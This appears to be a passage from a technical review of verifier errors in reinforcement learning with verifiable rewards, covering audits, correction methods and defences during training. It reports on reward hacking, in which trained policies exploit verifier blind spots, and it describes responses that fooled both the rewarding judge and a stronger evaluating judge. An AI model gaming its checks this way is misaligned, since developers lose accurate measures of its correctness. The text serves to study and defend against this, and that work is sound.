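### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

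A rising reward can hide falling accuracy. Let *p* be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and *h* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every right response, the share of right responses is

$$C = p(1 - h)$$

Suppose *p* rises from 50% to 80% during training while *h* rises from 30% to 60%. The reward goes up, but the share of right responses falls from 35% to 32%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that this happens when

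$$p\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1 - h)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the accuracy lost because more of the accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more responses.

Whether training improves accuracy can depend on how many of the accepted responses are wrong at the start. In one of their simulations, accuracy improved when 10% were wrong, improved and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout the run when 50% were. Accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share, so they can become harder to remove as they become more common.

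Moya and colleagues then prove that a developer cannot, in general, detect the problem from the training record, even if it includes every question, response, verdict and gradient. Two cases can have the same policy and the same verdicts even though every accepted response is right in the first and some are wrong in the second. The policy receives the same rewards in both, so it learns the same things and the training records are identical. An alarm based only on that record must therefore go off equally often in both cases.

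The proof rules out methods that look only for patterns in the rewards or in how the policy changes, if they are supposed to work for every possible verifier error. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing the number of right responses. A person can still spot a wrong answer by reading it, because recalculating a sum adds information about what is right that the verdicts don't contain.

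An audit independently checks some of the responses the verifier accepted and finds ones that are wrong. Moya and colleagues use the results to add a correction to each training update that makes these errors less likely. They remove any part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the probability the errors lose then goes to correct responses.

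They tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B with a task that required replacing a series of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted response, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of them gave 95.2%.

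This is strong evidence that partial audits can work, but the task was unusually favourable. It had one obvious shortcut, exact audit labels and no false negatives. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses is also a lot of work at a realistic scale. If each training step produces 8,192 responses and the verifier accepts half, that means 1,024 audits per step. At the price Chen and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's reasoned verdicts, 500 steps would cost about $1,700. A model that does the audits could also make the same mistakes as the verifier.

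### Defences during training

Using rules first protects the right answers that they recognise, but it doesn't protect the model behind them. A response without an answer fails the rules, so an ordinary cascade sends it straight to the model, where a false positive would earn a reward. A simple check between the two prevents this:

1. Accept the response if the rules find a match.
2. If the response has no readable final answer, or if it loops or breaks off before giving one, label it NO ANSWER and give it no reward.
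3. Send only the remaining responses to the model.

CompassVerifier's "invalid" label can catch broken responses that a program misses. The developer should count how often it appears and read some responses if that number changes suddenly. Cut-off responses need more care, since some contain sound reasoning and were cut off only because they reached the length limit. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising them can add noise, and that leaving them out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

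Developers can train the verifier on responses that stop before reaching an answer, labeled "incorrect". In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, this reduced the false positive rate on responses with no real answer to 0.1%, but the researchers tested it only on a fixed set of responses. Another team fine-tuned a judge on responses it had wrongly accepted, then used it in training. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses seen with the original judge no longer occurred. A new search still found responses that the fine-tuned judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so developers can't assume that one round of fine-tuning is enough.

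Audits should use the policy's current responses, because a test set collected before training can't contain habits the policy learns later. Every 50 steps, for example, the developer could check 60 randomly chosen accepted responses. If 5% of the accepted responses are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} = 95\%$$

Checking some rejected responses as well shows whether the policy has started to write correct answers in a form the verifier doesn't recognise. If the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones rises, the developer should stop the run, fix the verifier and return to a checkpoint from before the rise. Continuing from the latest checkpoint would keep what the policy learned from being rewarded for wrong answers.

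Occasional correct rewards may not remove that habit. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect checker on every tenth step let a stalled policy start improving again. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded.

If another model does the audits, the developer should keep its verdicts out of the reward or measure progress with a separate check. A policy trained on the auditor's verdicts can learn to exploit the auditor's mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments on open-ended writing in which the policy's responses fooled both the judge that gave the rewards and the stronger judge that measured the results.

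### Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters. The difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in the experiments with flipped rewards shows that tolerance for errors can vary widely between models.

Some Qwen models can improve with rewards that carry no information. In one study, rewarding responses at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *J* is zero for random rewards, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each question, it reproduced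 the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

A higher MATH-500 score after training is therefore weak evidence that the verifier works. To find out how much the verifier contributes, a developer should repeat the run with random rewards and with a policy from another model family, and test both on questions published after the models' training data ends.
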